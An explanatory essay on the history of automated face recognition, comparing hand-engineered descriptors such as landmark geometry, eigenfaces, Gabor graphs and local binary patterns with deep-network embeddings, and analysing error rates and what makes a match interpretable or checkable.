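# Why deep learning replaced hand-engineered features in face recognition, and what was lost

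## What a face recognition system does, and three meanings of "interpretable"

Face recognition software automatically compares photographs of faces to identify the people in them. People use it to unlock phones, airports use it to match passengers to their passports, and police use it to search collections of mugshots for a face from a security camera. Woody Bledsoe and his colleagues began developing face recognition in the 1960s, with human operators who marked the corners of the eyes and other landmarks by hand. In 1973, Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system. For some forty years after that, people designed the measurements and texture codes that computers used to compare faces. Deep networks replaced those designs between about 2013 and 2015. A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing millions of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers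 on labelled photographs until the network as a whole can tell one person from another.

Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, credit deep networks with unprecedented gains in accuracy but call their features "highly discriminative but opaque". This common complaint implies that the older features were less opaque. Whether they were depends on what a face recognition system computes and what "opaque" means.

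### From photograph to score

*DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) divides face recognition into four stages: detect, align, represent and classify. The system, built at Facebook, was among the first of the new deep networks, but these stages were already conventional.

Detection finds the part of the picture that contains a face. Alignment moves that face into a standard position. The DeepFace software first locates six points on the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth, then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the points fall on six fixed anchors. These two-dimensional adjustments cannot correct for a turned head, so the software then locates 67 points, fits them to an average three-dimensional face shape and warps the picture, triangle by triangle, into a frontal view. After alignment, a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the face in every picture.

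The third stage, which most writers call feature extraction, converts the aligned picture into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face in later steps. The system stores a template when someone enrols. When a new photograph arrives, it computes a second template in the same way and compares the two. Some operators also keep the original picture so that a person can look at it later.

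The comparison yields a single number, the similarity score. In the simplest version of DeepFace, the software scales both templates, *a* and *b*, to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Identical templates score 1, and the score falls as two templates diverge. The system then compares the score with a threshold that someone chose beforehand and reports a match if the score reaches it.

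Verification requires one such comparison, for example to check whether a traveller matches a passport. Identification searches a gallery of known people for the person in a photograph. If that person is certain to be in the gallery, the software only has to rank the candidates. At a stadium gate with a watch list, most people who pass the camera are not in the gallery, and the correct result for them is no match. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat the watch list as the general case and verification as a watch list of one.

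Investigators often use no threshold. The software then returns its best candidates in order, however weak, and a human examiner picks one or none. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019), which runs the main public tests of this software, found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first, but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. The examiner has to make that distinction.

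### Two kinds of error

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. Patrick Grother, who runs the NIST tests, explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that this is why no single percentage can express an algorithm's accuracy.

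Scores from different developers are also on different scales, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product is not comparable to 0.6 in another. NIST therefore fixes the FMR and sets each algorithm's threshold to produce it. For the false match figures in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST used an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000. The main verification test uses a stricter default of one in a million. At that setting, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a newcomer that ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms on border photographs had an FNMR of 0.0108, meaning it rejected about 11 in every 1,000 genuine pairs.

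Research papers usually report this trade-off as a true accept rate (TAR, or one minus FNMR) at a fixed false accept rate (FAR, another name for FMR). Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, quote a TAR of 81.43% at 0.1% FAR for a network called CosFace on one collection of test photographs. With a threshold that let through one impostor pair in 1,000, CosFace accepted about 814 of every 1,000 genuine pairs and rejected the other 186. On an easier collection, the same network reached 99.15% "accuracy", the share of all pairs it got right. The two figures differ partly because the photographs do, but plain accuracy is also a poor guide to performance when false matches have to be rare.

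In a search they have to be very rare. Most search algorithms, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains, make one comparison for each of the N people in the gallery, so the expected number of false matches is N × FMR. At an FMR of 0.01%, one in 10,000, a search through a million strangers returns about 100 of them as matches. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

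which in this case is as good as certain. An FMR of one in a million still produces one false match per search on average, and a 63% chance of at least one. To bring that chance down to 1%, the FMR has to fall to about one in 100 million. Galleries of a million are not large by current standards, either: the biggest known database reportedly holds 50 billion faces, as Kim and colleagues note. The formula does not fit every product. A significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some of them hold the rate of false alarms steady as the gallery grows. For those, NIST has to run the searches and count.

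### Why photographs of one person differ so much

An ideal template would be the same for every photograph of one person and different for each person. Lighting, pose, expression, age, glasses and blur can change a person's template, and twins, relatives and chance lookalikes can have similar ones. In the NIST tests, poor photography mainly raises the FNMR. False matches arise mostly from anatomical resemblance and occur even among pristine pictures.

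Variation within one person is the larger of the two problems, and Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) measured it in *Face Recognition*. They used photographs of 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches, aligned by the eyes and nose. The pictures of each man differed in one respect at a time: light from the left or the right, a 34-degree turn of the head, a smile, or closed eyes with an open mouth. The researchers counted a face as missed if its left-lit and right-lit pictures differed more than pictures of that man and at least one other man under the same light. When they compared raw pixel brightness, they missed all 25 faces, and moving the lamp changed each man's picture more than swapping him for any of the other 24.

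They then tried 107 variants of processing that engineers believed were less sensitive to lighting, including edge maps, brightness gradients and filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. Most variants still missed more than half the faces. The best, filters that respond to horizontal structure such as the eyes and mouth, missed 20%. The sample was small, and the researchers tested simple distances between processed pictures rather than a full recognition system. In other ways the test was easier than everyday use, where light, pose and expression vary at once and noses are not lined up beforehand.

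People have similar trouble with strangers. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, gave volunteers 40 photographs, 20 of each of two people, to sort into one pile per person. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* (Bindemann and Hole, 2020) reports that the 20 volunteers who did not know the faces made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5, and none sorted the photographs correctly. Volunteers who knew the two people were almost perfect.

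When later researchers repeated the task but told the volunteers in advance that there were only two people, the volunteers made almost no errors. This suggests that the strangers could tell the two faces apart well enough but didn't know how much one face can vary. A face recognition system is usually in the strangers' position, because it has only one or a few pictures of each enrolled person. It therefore needs a general rule for which differences to discount, and older and newer systems get that rule from different sources.

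### Designed, fitted and learned templates

A hand-engineered descriptor is a template that a computer calculates with a formula designed by people. The formula may take ratios of distances between landmarks or, as in the local binary pattern histogram, count small texture patterns in each part of the face. The designers decide what the formula should discount, based on their ideas about faces and light.

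An embedding is a template, usually 128 to 512 numbers long, that a deep network computes after being trained to tell people apart. Nobody decides what each number should measure. The network learns which differences to ignore by training on photographs of the same people under many conditions.

Much of the field's work before 2014 lay between these two. In Eigenfaces, a method from the 1990s, Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland described each face as a weighted sum of standard images. They chose this form of description, and a computer derived the standard images from a set of photographs. Other researchers kept a hand-engineered descriptor and fitted only the comparison, for instance by weighting some entries of the template more than others. The most successful system of this period using a large labelled collection relied on a statistical model called Joint Bayesian, fitted to 99,773 photographs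 of 2,995 people.

Taigman and colleagues write that the leading hand-engineered systems had also come to use tens of thousands of image descriptors each, so the templates that deep networks replaced were seldom short enough for a person to read through. The new systems still relied on some hand design. DeepFace's network takes raw pixels as input, but the software that finds its alignment points uses local binary pattern histograms.

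### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Kim and colleagues say embeddings are opaque because it is difficult to disentangle which attributes of a face contribute to a match. This explanation combines two complaints, that the numbers in the template have no stated meaning and that nobody can divide a decision among its causes. Lawyers and auditors often have a third complaint, that they cannot access the system's workings at all. Each of these problems can occur without the others, so each needs its own term.

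A component of a system is *nameable* if a person can state what it means. For example, one number in a template might be the distance between the pupils divided by the width of the face, which anyone can understand and check with a ruler. Nameability comes in degrees. An entry in a texture histogram is exactly defined as the number of spots in one patch of the face whose neighbours are brighter in a certain arrangement, but no everyday word describes it. An entry in an embedding has no such name or definition, so researchers have to find out after training what it responds to.

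A score is *traceable* if one can divide it among parts of the face, so that an examiner could see a match resting mostly on the eyes, say, or on the jaw. Some formulas allow this by construction. A common way to compare two texture histograms is the weighted chi-squared distance, which adds up one term for each entry:

d = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (aᵢ + bᵢ)

Each entry belongs to a known patch of the face, so the terms for one patch add up to that patch's share of the total. Taigman and colleagues also applied the same formula to DeepFace embeddings. The sum still splits into terms, but every entry of a DeepFace template depends on the whole aligned picture, so no term corresponds to a particular place on the face.

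A score can be traceable even if its components are not nameable. Jain and colleagues describe a network by Yin and others that is trained to tie each feature to a particular area of the face. A user can see where a feature responds but may not be able to say what it measures there.

A result is *checkable* if an outsider can follow how the system reached it, which depends on access as much as on mathematics. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) sets out the rules for submitting software to the NIST verification test, which leave the template's format "entirely proprietary". NIST feeds in photographs and gets back templates, then a similarity score for each pair. It can work out from the scores how often an algorithm errs, but not why a particular pair scored as it did, whether the template is a hand-engineered descriptor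 or an embedding. Jain and colleagues raise the case of a trial in which prosecution and defence present conflicting results, each from its own proprietary black box.

If a university publishes a deep network's code and all its trained numbers, a defence expert can rerun the comparison that implicated a client and check that it gives exactly the same score, 0.83. But none of the 512 numbers in either template has a name, and the arithmetic doesn't assign any part of the 0.83 to the eyes or the chin. A company might instead compare faces by ten distances between landmarks and keep the list secret. Its own engineers could name every component and trace every score, but the accused would learn only that the software reported a match.

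## How hand-engineered face descriptors work and what they can represent

The oldest method in face recognition compares faces by a small set of measurements, such as ten distances between landmarks. Researchers later tried patterns that cover the whole face, filters placed at chosen points, and counts of small textures. In most of these designs, choosing what to ignore also determined which differences between people the template could record.

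### Distances between landmarks

Bledsoe's computer turned the operators' marks into distances and ratios between points such as the eye corners, the tip of the nose and the chin. A group at Bell Labs then drew up a list of up to 21 features, including hair shade, ear length and lip thickness (Turk and Pentland, 1991, *Eigenfaces for Recognition*). Most were people's subjective ratings, which a computer could not easily produce. Kanade demonstrated the automatic system of 1973 on 20 people, and Kelly, who wrote a similar doctoral thesis in the early 1970s, used 10 (Sáez Trigueros, Meng and Hartnett, 2018, *Face Recognition: From Traditional to Deep Learning Methods*).

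Ratios are useful because they don't depend on how far the person stands from the camera. Suppose the outer corners of someone's eyes are 90 mm apart and the chin is 120 mm below them. The ratio is 0.75 in a close-up and about the same from across a room. If the person turns 30 degrees to one side, the distance between the eye corners in the picture shrinks by a factor of the cosine of 30 degrees, to the equivalent of 78 mm. The vertical distance to the chin barely changes, so the ratio falls to 0.65. Opening the mouth lowers the chin and changes the ratio again. A ratio of 0.65 could therefore come from a turned head or a narrower face.

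Errors in placing the landmarks cause similar problems. If the eye corners are 60 pixels apart, an error of two pixels at each end can change the measured distance by up to 7%. Lighting matters less as long as the software can still find the landmarks, because changing the light does not move them. The template contains nothing about skin or the shape of the face between the landmarks, so two people with similar proportions get similar templates even if they otherwise look different.

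Turk and Pentland considered such methods fragile and hard to extend to more than one view of the head. They also cited psychological research which found that individual features and the relationships between them were not enough to explain how well adults recognise faces. Sáez Trigueros and colleagues describe an early test in which comparing gradient images, which record how sharply the brightness changes at each point, was more accurate than using landmark geometry. Geometry was faster and needed less memory.

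Landmark geometry is as interpretable as any face recognition method has been. Each number is a facial measurement that can be named. If the score is a sum of squared differences between ratios, each term compares one ratio across two faces, so the score can be traced to particular ratios. The field's most influential work of the early 1990s gave up most of this interpretability, more than twenty years before deep networks took over.

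### Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces

Turk and Pentland criticized earlier researchers for paying little attention to which aspects of a face matter for identification. They proposed to learn this from face images, without deciding beforehand whether eyes or noses were important.

Turk and Pentland's method treats a picture as a list of brightness values, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 65,536 numbers. The computer averages a set of training pictures to get a mean face, Ψ, and subtracts it from each of them. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the pattern of light and dark along which the training pictures differ most, followed by the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each pattern has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. It looks like a ghostly face, and they called it an eigenface.

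The template of a new picture Γ holds one number for each eigenface u that the designers keep:

ωₖ = uₖᵀ (Γ − Ψ)

The computer subtracts the mean face from an image, multiplies the result by an eigenface pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get one number. Many of Turk and Pentland's tests used seven eigenfaces derived from 16 pictures, so each template had seven numbers. The system compared two templates by the straight-line distance between them.

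Adding each eigenface to the mean face, in the proportions the template gives, produces an approximate reconstruction of the original picture. Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby, whose work on storing pictures of faces inspired the method, needed about 40 eigenfaces to describe pictures of 115 white men with errors of about 2% per pixel. The reconstruction shows what the template kept, but it is harder to see what was lost, because many different pictures, most of them nothing like a face, yield the same seven numbers. To deal with this, Turk and Pentland also measured how far each picture lay from its reconstruction.

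Eigenfaces are not nameable, since nothing ties the third pattern to the nose or to any other feature. They are not easily traceable either, although every step is simple arithmetic. Write δ for the difference between two pictures at each pixel. The squared distance between their templates is then

d² = Σ M(p,q) · δ(p) · δ(q)

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels p and q, and the eigenfaces fix the number M for each pair. Some pairs lie within the eye area and some within the chin, but a great many join an eye pixel to a chin pixel. To give the eyes a share of the distance, someone has to decide how to divide the mixed terms, and the formula offers no basis for doing so.

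Principal component analysis keeps the patterns that vary most across pictures, whatever causes the variation. In Turk and Pentland's tests with 16 people, accuracy was 96% when the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted and 64% when the face appeared larger or smaller. Changing the size of a face moves every feature onto different pixels. The lighting changes in these tests were fairly mild. When the light source moves further, the patterns that the method keeps mostly describe the lighting.

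Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, tackled this by giving the computer the names of the people in the pictures. Their method looks for a set of patterns W that maximises a ratio:

W = arg max |Wᵀ S_B W| / |Wᵀ S_W W|

S_B measures how far apart the average pictures of different people lie, and S_W measures how far each person's pictures scatter around that person's own average. A good pattern separates people and gives nearly the same value for every picture of one person. Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1936 to classify species, so the researchers called the patterns Fisherfaces. The calculation fails if there are fewer pictures than pixels, because some patterns then give a within-person scatter of zero. The researchers therefore first used principal component analysis to reduce each picture to fewer numbers. With c people in the training set,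 the method yields at most c − 1 patterns.

A weighted sum of pixels can remove much of the effect of lighting because of how matte surfaces reflect light. The brightness of a point on a matte surface is its reflectance multiplied by a term that depends on the angle between the surface and the light. If nothing casts a shadow, every image of a face from one viewpoint under a single distant light is therefore a weighted sum of the same three images. A pattern of pixel weights at right angles to all three gives the same value wherever the light is. Noses cast shadows and skin shines, so the cancellation is incomplete, and the best patterns put little weight on the areas where it fails.

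The researchers first tested this on five people, training on pictures with the lamp nearly in front of the face and testing with it 45 degrees off to the side or above. Eigenfaces, using ten numbers per picture, misidentified 41.5% of the pictures, while Fisherfaces, using four, misidentified 4.6%. In a second collection, 16 people changed expression and put on or took off glasses. The fitted patterns gave little weight to the area around the mouth, which moves with expression, and more to the nose, cheeks and brow, although no one had designed them to do so.

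They then relabelled 36 pictures as "wearing glasses" or "not wearing glasses" and ran the same calculation. This produced a single pattern that detected glasses with a 5.3% error rate. Eigenfaces, which ignore labels, had a 52.6% error rate, no better than guessing. Whether the method ignored glasses or detected them therefore depended on the labels. A deep network also learns its rule from labels.

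However, Fisherfaces learned much less than deep networks do. Each pixel has one fixed weight in each pattern, whatever the picture shows, and the method works only if a given pixel always falls on the same part of the face. Belhumeur and colleagues did not try to handle turned heads. They conjectured that the patterns would also help with people outside the training set, but made no claim about databases much larger than their own.

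### Gabor filters and elastic graphs

Closing the eyes changes every number in an eigenface template, because each number depends on the whole picture. Other researchers avoided this by describing small areas of the face separately. Sáez Trigueros and colleagues point out that two pictures that differ only in the eyes will then differ only in the entries computed around the eyes.

*Face Recognition by Elastic Bunch Graph Matching* (Wiskott, Fellous and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the best-known systems of this kind, which takes its measurements with Gabor wavelets. A Gabor wavelet is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. The computer lays the patch over a point in the picture, multiplies it by the brightness values underneath and adds up the products. The result is large where the picture contains edges or lines of about the same width and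 direction as the stripes. On an evenly lit blank area the light and dark stripes cancel to zero, so adding the same amount of light everywhere has no effect. A set of these measurements at one point, with stripes of several widths in several directions, is called a *jet*.

Each measurement has a strength and a phase. The phase records where the stripes fall relative to the edge. Strength changes little when the computer moves the patch by a pixel or two, so it is a stable basis for comparing faces. Phase changes quickly, and Wiskott and colleagues used it to place the points accurately.

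They then represented a face as a graph. Its nodes sit on points such as the pupils and the corners of the mouth, each with its jet, and its edges record the distances between nodes. To place the nodes on a new face, the software uses a model of what each point usually looks like. People marked the points by hand on a small set of sample faces, and the software combined the sample graphs into a "bunch graph", whose eye node, for example, holds the jets of many different eyes. The software lays this graph over the new picture and moves the nodes until the jets match well without distorting the graph too much. It picks the best-fitting sample separately at each node, so a new face can match one person's eyes and another's mouth.

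The comparison of two faces averages over the N nodes:

S = (1/N) Σ s(Jₙ, J′ₙ)

where s is the similarity of the two jets at node n. A score in this form is traceable, because one can read off how much the left eye contributed and how much the tip of the nose did. The jets are less nameable than distances were. "Strong response to fine horizontal stripes at the left mouth corner" is an exact description, but few people would use it to describe a face.

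These local descriptions held up well in later comparisons. In *A Comparative Study of Local Matching Approach for Face Recognition*, Zou, Ji and Nagy (2007) found that Gabor features were robust to changes in illumination and that a small part of the face was surprisingly good for telling people apart. But Adini and colleagues had already found limits to this robustness when they changed the direction of the light.

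The designers of a graph choose where the nodes go, how wide the stripes are and which way they run. Wiskott and colleagues needed differently structured graphs for heads turned far to the side. Every face is measured the same way at the nodes, and a difference at the mouth affects S in the same way whether it comes from a smile or from a different person's mouth.

### Local binary patterns

A local binary pattern (LBP) is an even simpler description of a small area. Timo Ojala and colleagues invented it to classify textures. Ahonen, Hadid and Pietikäinen applied it to faces in *Face Recognition with Local Binary Patterns* (2004).

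The computer compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. A neighbour at least as bright as the centre pixel gets a 1, and a darker neighbour gets a 0. Suppose the centre has a brightness of 100 and the neighbours have the values in this table, listed clockwise from the top left.

| Neighbour | 90 | 120 | 60 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 130 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
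| Weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

The bits form the string 01011010. Adding the weights of the 1 bits gives the code 2 + 8 + 16 + 64 = 90.

Brightening every pixel by 30 raises the centre to 130 and the neighbours to 120, 150, 90, 230, 130, 110, 160 and 100. Every comparison comes out the same, so the code is still 90. Any change that keeps the pixels in the same order of brightness also leaves the code unchanged. This includes changes in contrast or camera exposure, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of the brightness scale.

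A shadow's edge can change the order of the pixel values. If it falls just below the centre pixel and halves the light on the bottom row, the values there drop from 100, 80 and 130 to 50, 40 and 65. The string becomes 01010000 and the code falls from 90 to 10.

A single code carries little information, so the computer counts how often each one occurs. It first shortens the list of 256 possible codes. A code is *uniform* if its bits, read in a circle, change between 0 and 1 at most twice. The 58 uniform codes correspond to recognisable shapes such as a flat area, a spot or a straight edge, and they made up a little under 90% of the codes found in Ojala's texture pictures. Each uniform code gets its own bin and all the others share one, which gives a histogram of 59 counts. The code 90 changes six times, so it belongs in the shared bin.

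The code 10 changes four times, so it also goes into the shared bin for non-uniform codes, and the shadow would leave the histogram unchanged for this pixel. On smoother skin, the shadow would change the histogram. If all nine pixels have a brightness of 100, every bit is 1 and the code is 255, which represents a flat area. The same shadow along the bottom row turns the string into 11110001, code 143. That code is uniform and belongs to the bin for one particular straight edge, so the histogram includes an edge where the face has none.

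Ahonen and colleagues kept track of where the textures were by dividing the face into a grid, typically seven by seven, and making a separate histogram for each window. The 49 histograms, placed end to end, form a template of 2,891 numbers. A histogram doesn't record where in its window a pattern occurred, so a slightly misaligned face produces nearly the same template. Larger windows tolerate more misalignment but lose more of the face's layout, and recognition became less accurate as the windows grew.

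LBP deliberately discards information that can matter. In the example, where the centre is 100, a neighbour of 101 and a neighbour of 200 both get a 1, so a faint line and a deep crease can have the same code. LBP also ignores overall brightness, so two faces that differ only in an even shade of skin get identical templates. Because the comparison has a hard threshold, small changes in brightness can also alter the code. The fifth neighbour in the example is exactly as bright as the centre, and if camera noise lowers it from 100 to 99, the code changes from 90 to 74.

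Lighting changes in real rooms also go well beyond what the formula can correct for. Ahonen and colleagues searched a gallery of 1,196 people with new photographs of some of them. With all windows weighted equally, LBP ranked the right person first for 93% of photographs with a different facial expression but only 51% of those taken under different lighting. LBP still did better than their versions of eigenfaces and graph matching on most of the tests, but under changed lighting eigenfaces did better than unweighted LBP, at 65%.

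Any fixed formula that works on a few neighbouring pixels has this problem. The edge of a shadow and the edge of a nostril can have the same nine brightness values. When they do, they get the same code, and only the rest of the picture shows which is which. LBP's designers could make it ignore changes in exposure because those have a simple mathematical form, but the kinds of change that happen to one person's face have no such form. A fixed formula also doesn't improve with more photographs, because it has no parameters to adjust.

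### Tracing an LBP match to parts of the face

Ahonen and colleagues compared templates with the weighted chi-squared distance, which gives each window of the face its own weight. If a pattern occurs 12 times in a window of one photograph and 8 times in the same window of the other, its term is (12 − 8)² / (12 + 8) = 0.8. That term adds 3.2 to the distance if the window covers an eye and has a weight of 4, but only 0.8 if the window has a weight of 1. Adding up the 59 terms for each window gives 49 subtotals, one per window, which an examiner could print as a map over the face.

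The weights can also be inspected. Ahonen and colleagues tested each window by itself, averaged the results for the left and right halves of the face, and gave the worst fifth of the windows a weight of 0, the best tenth 4, the next best tenth 2, and the rest 1. On test photographs of people whose pictures they had not used to set the weights, this raised recognition under different lighting from 52% to 77%. They added no new measurements, so the gain came entirely from using examples to decide how much each part of the face should count.

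A map like this could show that most of the distance between two photographs comes from the left cheek, but not whether a new beard, a shadow or a different person caused it. The window's 59 subtotals might help a little by showing extra edges in one direction, but a single count is not informative on its own. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, tested how well individual LBP entries could tell one person's photographs from everyone else's. Most did hardly better than chance, and they did about as poorly at recognizing attributes such as "male" and "bald".

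### High-dimensional descriptors and Joint Bayesian

While some researchers trained classifiers for attributes that people can name, others made the texture descriptors much longer. Chen et al. (2013), in *Blessing of Dimensionality*, showed that length was critical to high performance. Their descriptor of about 100,000 numbers used only LBP, but it clearly outperformed shorter versions of itself and the best earlier systems. Instead of laying one grid over the whole face, such a descriptor takes its measurements around landmarks, at several magnifications. The version that Sun and colleagues tested had 21 landmarks and 99,120 numbers. The total comes from five magnifications, a four-by-four grid of cells at each, and the usual 59 bins:

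21 × 5 × 16 × 59 = 99,120

At this stage, each number in the template can still be traced to one cell near one landmark, and a chi-squared distance would split into 21 subtotals.

Two later steps made it harder to trace a number back to one part of the face. The first was compression. A list of 99,120 numbers is slow to compare and too long for most statistical methods, so researchers shortened it to a few hundred or a few thousand. With principal component analysis, each number in the short list is a weighted sum of the entire long list, so it mixes measurements from the eyes, nose and mouth. Chen et al. also devised a sparse method, in which most of the weights are zero, that cut computation and storage more than a hundredfold without losing accuracy. It was designed for speed, and the nonzero weights need not come from one part of the face. *Fisher Vector Faces in the Wild* (Simonyan et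 al., 2013) started with another long descriptor, which other researchers had designed for general object recognition, and compressed it with a projection learned from examples.

The comparison itself did more to blur the trace. Many of the best systems replaced chi-squared with the Joint Bayesian model of Chen, Cao and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Face Revisited*. The model starts from the assumption that a template x, after subtracting the average template, is a sum of two parts:

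x = μ + ε

Here μ is the same in every photograph of a person, and ε varies from one photograph to the next with the lighting, pose and expression. Both follow bell-shaped distributions. The model learns from the labelled photographs how widely each part varies and which entries vary together. It then divides the probability of the two templates if they share one μ by their probability if they have separate ones. The score is the logarithm of that ratio.

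The behaviour of this score is easiest to see for a template with one entry. Suppose that entry varies as much between people as it does between photographs of one person, with a variance of 1 for each. Apart from constants, the score works out as

r = (2/3) x₁x₂ − (1/6)(x₁² + x₂²)

If both photographs have the average value, 0, the score is 0. If both have the unusual value 2, the score is 1.33, and if one has 2 and the other −2, it is −4. An ordinary distance would be zero in the first two cases. Joint Bayesian treats agreement on an unusual value as stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one, just as a shared scar is stronger evidence than shared brown eyes. Earlier Bayesian methods could not make this distinction because they used only the difference between two templates, and Chen and colleagues based their argument for the joint model on this limitation.

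For a full template, the formula is

r = x₁ᵀAx₁ + x₂ᵀAx₂ − 2x₁ᵀGx₂

where A and G are square tables of numbers calculated from what the model has learned. In one of their experiments Chen and colleagues compressed the template to 2,000 entries, so each table had four million. The last term multiplies every entry of one template by every entry of the other. Most of the information lies there: when Chen and colleagues set G to zero, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% of pure guessing.

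If the compression is a weighted sum, an engineer can still try to trace such a score back to the landmarks by multiplying everything out and grouping the results by landmark. For a descriptor with 21 landmarks, the last term then splits into 21 × 21 = 441 blocks. Of these, 21 pair a landmark in one photograph with the same landmark in the other. The remaining 420 pair different landmarks, such as the left eye in one photograph and the chin in the other, and there is no obvious way to assign them to either landmark. Each of the two terms in A depends on only one photograph, and Chen and colleagues describe them as adjusting the boundary between match and non-match to suit the image.

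Chen and colleagues proved that the Joint Bayesian score stays the same under any reversible linear mixing of the template's entries. An engineer could replace each entry with a different blend of all 2,000, refit the model and get identical scores for every pair of faces. The model's accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer a template whose entries each stand for a place on the face over a mixed one.

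Joint Bayesian brought hand-engineered systems somewhat closer to deep learning because, like Fisherfaces, it used labelled photographs to learn which differences to discount. But this learning began only after the LBP formula had produced its codes. If a shadow and a crease produced the same counts, no adjustment of A and G could separate them.

Results also became harder for an outsider to check. To recompute a chi-squared score between two LBP templates, a defence expert needs the two photographs, the published formula, the alignment procedure and the 49 window weights. Recomputing a Joint Bayesian score also requires the compression weights and the tables A and G, whose values depend on which people and photographs the developer used to fit them.

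## Early tests of features that people can name

Engineers and forensic scientists tried to identify people by features that anyone could describe, such as nose width, jaw shape or the presence of a beard. These features performed poorly in most of the tests, though not always because they were nameable.

### Measurements against pictures

By 1990, researchers had proposed many ways to recognise faces but had seldom compared them on the same photographs. In 1992, Brunelli and Poggio reported the first results of a project to make such comparisons in *Face Recognition through Geometrical Features*. They had four photographs of each of 47 people, two taken in one session and two taken some weeks later. Everyone looked into the camera, and the same powerful lamp lit every face, although some sunlight came in through the windows.

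The software found the eyes by sliding a picture of one researcher's eyes across each photograph at five sizes. It rescaled the face so the eyes were 55 pixels apart, then took 22 measurements. These covered the thickness and height of the eyebrows, the position and size of the nose and mouth, the width of the face at the cheekbones and jaw, and eleven distances that traced the chin. To recognise someone, it picked the person whose stored measurements were closest, giving more weight to measurements the researchers thought reliable.

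The measurements were not very stable. Their variance between people was only two to three times their variance between pictures of one person, or about one and a half times in standard deviation. Accuracy improved when the researchers averaged several pictures of each person and fell as they added more people. They suggested using geometry for small databases or for quick screening before a better method.

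A year later, Brunelli and Poggio (1993), in *Face recognition: features versus templates*, tested geometry against template matching. A template is a small stored picture that the computer lays over the new photograph and compares with it almost pixel by pixel. Geometry identified about 90% of the test pictures correctly, and template matching identified all of them.

The test conditions favoured template matching. Every face was frontal, and the main lamp never moved, which avoided the changes in lighting that make comparisons of raw brightness unreliable. The test also included only forty-seven people, too few to show how either method would perform on a police database. But the conditions were easy for the geometric method too, and it still got about one picture in ten wrong. Template matching, the more accurate method, stored arrays of grey values instead of named measurements such as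 nose width. If the computer matches the eyes, nose and mouth as separate patches, though, a person can still see how much each one contributed to the score.

Earlier results for geometry had been worse. Kanade's system reached 75% at best on its 20 people, using one picture of each for reference and one for testing. *Pattern recognition by unsupervised metric learning*, a mid-1990s patent by Cox and Yianilos, describes an early experiment in which people answered a questionnaire about 22 features of each face. Other people then tried to identify faces from the answers, in collections of 64 to 255, and got about half right.

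*Feature-Based Face Recognition Using Mixture-Distance* (Cox, Ghosn and Yianilos, 1996) reported the best result for measurements, identifying 95% of faces in a database of 685 people from 30 distances. Unlike in Brunelli and Poggio's work, people marked the landmarks by hand, and a statistical model learned how to weight the distances. With as little as one picture per person, there was too little data to measure how much one person's measurements vary, so the model estimated a sensible scale for that variation from groups of similar faces.

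Cox and Yianilos admit that they used the test pictures to choose one setting of their method. This amounts to some training on the test set, so the figure may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Even so, the result counts against the idea that facial proportions carry too little information to tell people apart. Much of the difficulty was in getting software to measure those proportions. Marking faces by hand was impractical for a large system because, at about 35 points per face, a gallery of a million people would need about 35 million marks.

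### Measuring faces as evidence

In a criminal case, a forensic scientist has time to mark two photographs by hand. The practice goes back to Alphonse Bertillon, who identified offenders for the French police in the nineteenth century by measuring their bodies. Forensic scientists now compare a still from a security camera with a photograph of a suspect.

In *Failure of anthropometry as a facial identification technique using high-quality photographs*, Kleinberg, Vanezis and Burton (2007) tested whether facial measurements could identify people in line-ups that psychologists had used before. Each line-up had one video image and ten photographs from a different camera, all of high quality. The researchers marked four points on each face: the outer corners of the eyes, the root of the nose and the middle of the line between the lips. They calculated proportions and angles from these points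 and looked for the photograph that best matched the video image. The measurements did not reliably identify the right person, and no landmark worked better than the others. The researchers advised against using the method as evidence in court.

Allen (2008), in *Exact solutions to Bayesian and maximum likelihood problems in facial identification*, points out that the proportions had been tried one at a time. The best single proportion picked the right person in 25% of cases, compared with 10% by guessing. But a person who matches on one proportion may differ on the next, and errors in several proportions tend to be correlated because the proportions share landmarks. Allen's method converts the measurements into new ones whose errors are independent and then combines them. In a simulated example, this raised the success rate from 20% to 93%. The simulation assumed that errors follow the same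 pattern for every face and that the database photographs contain no error.

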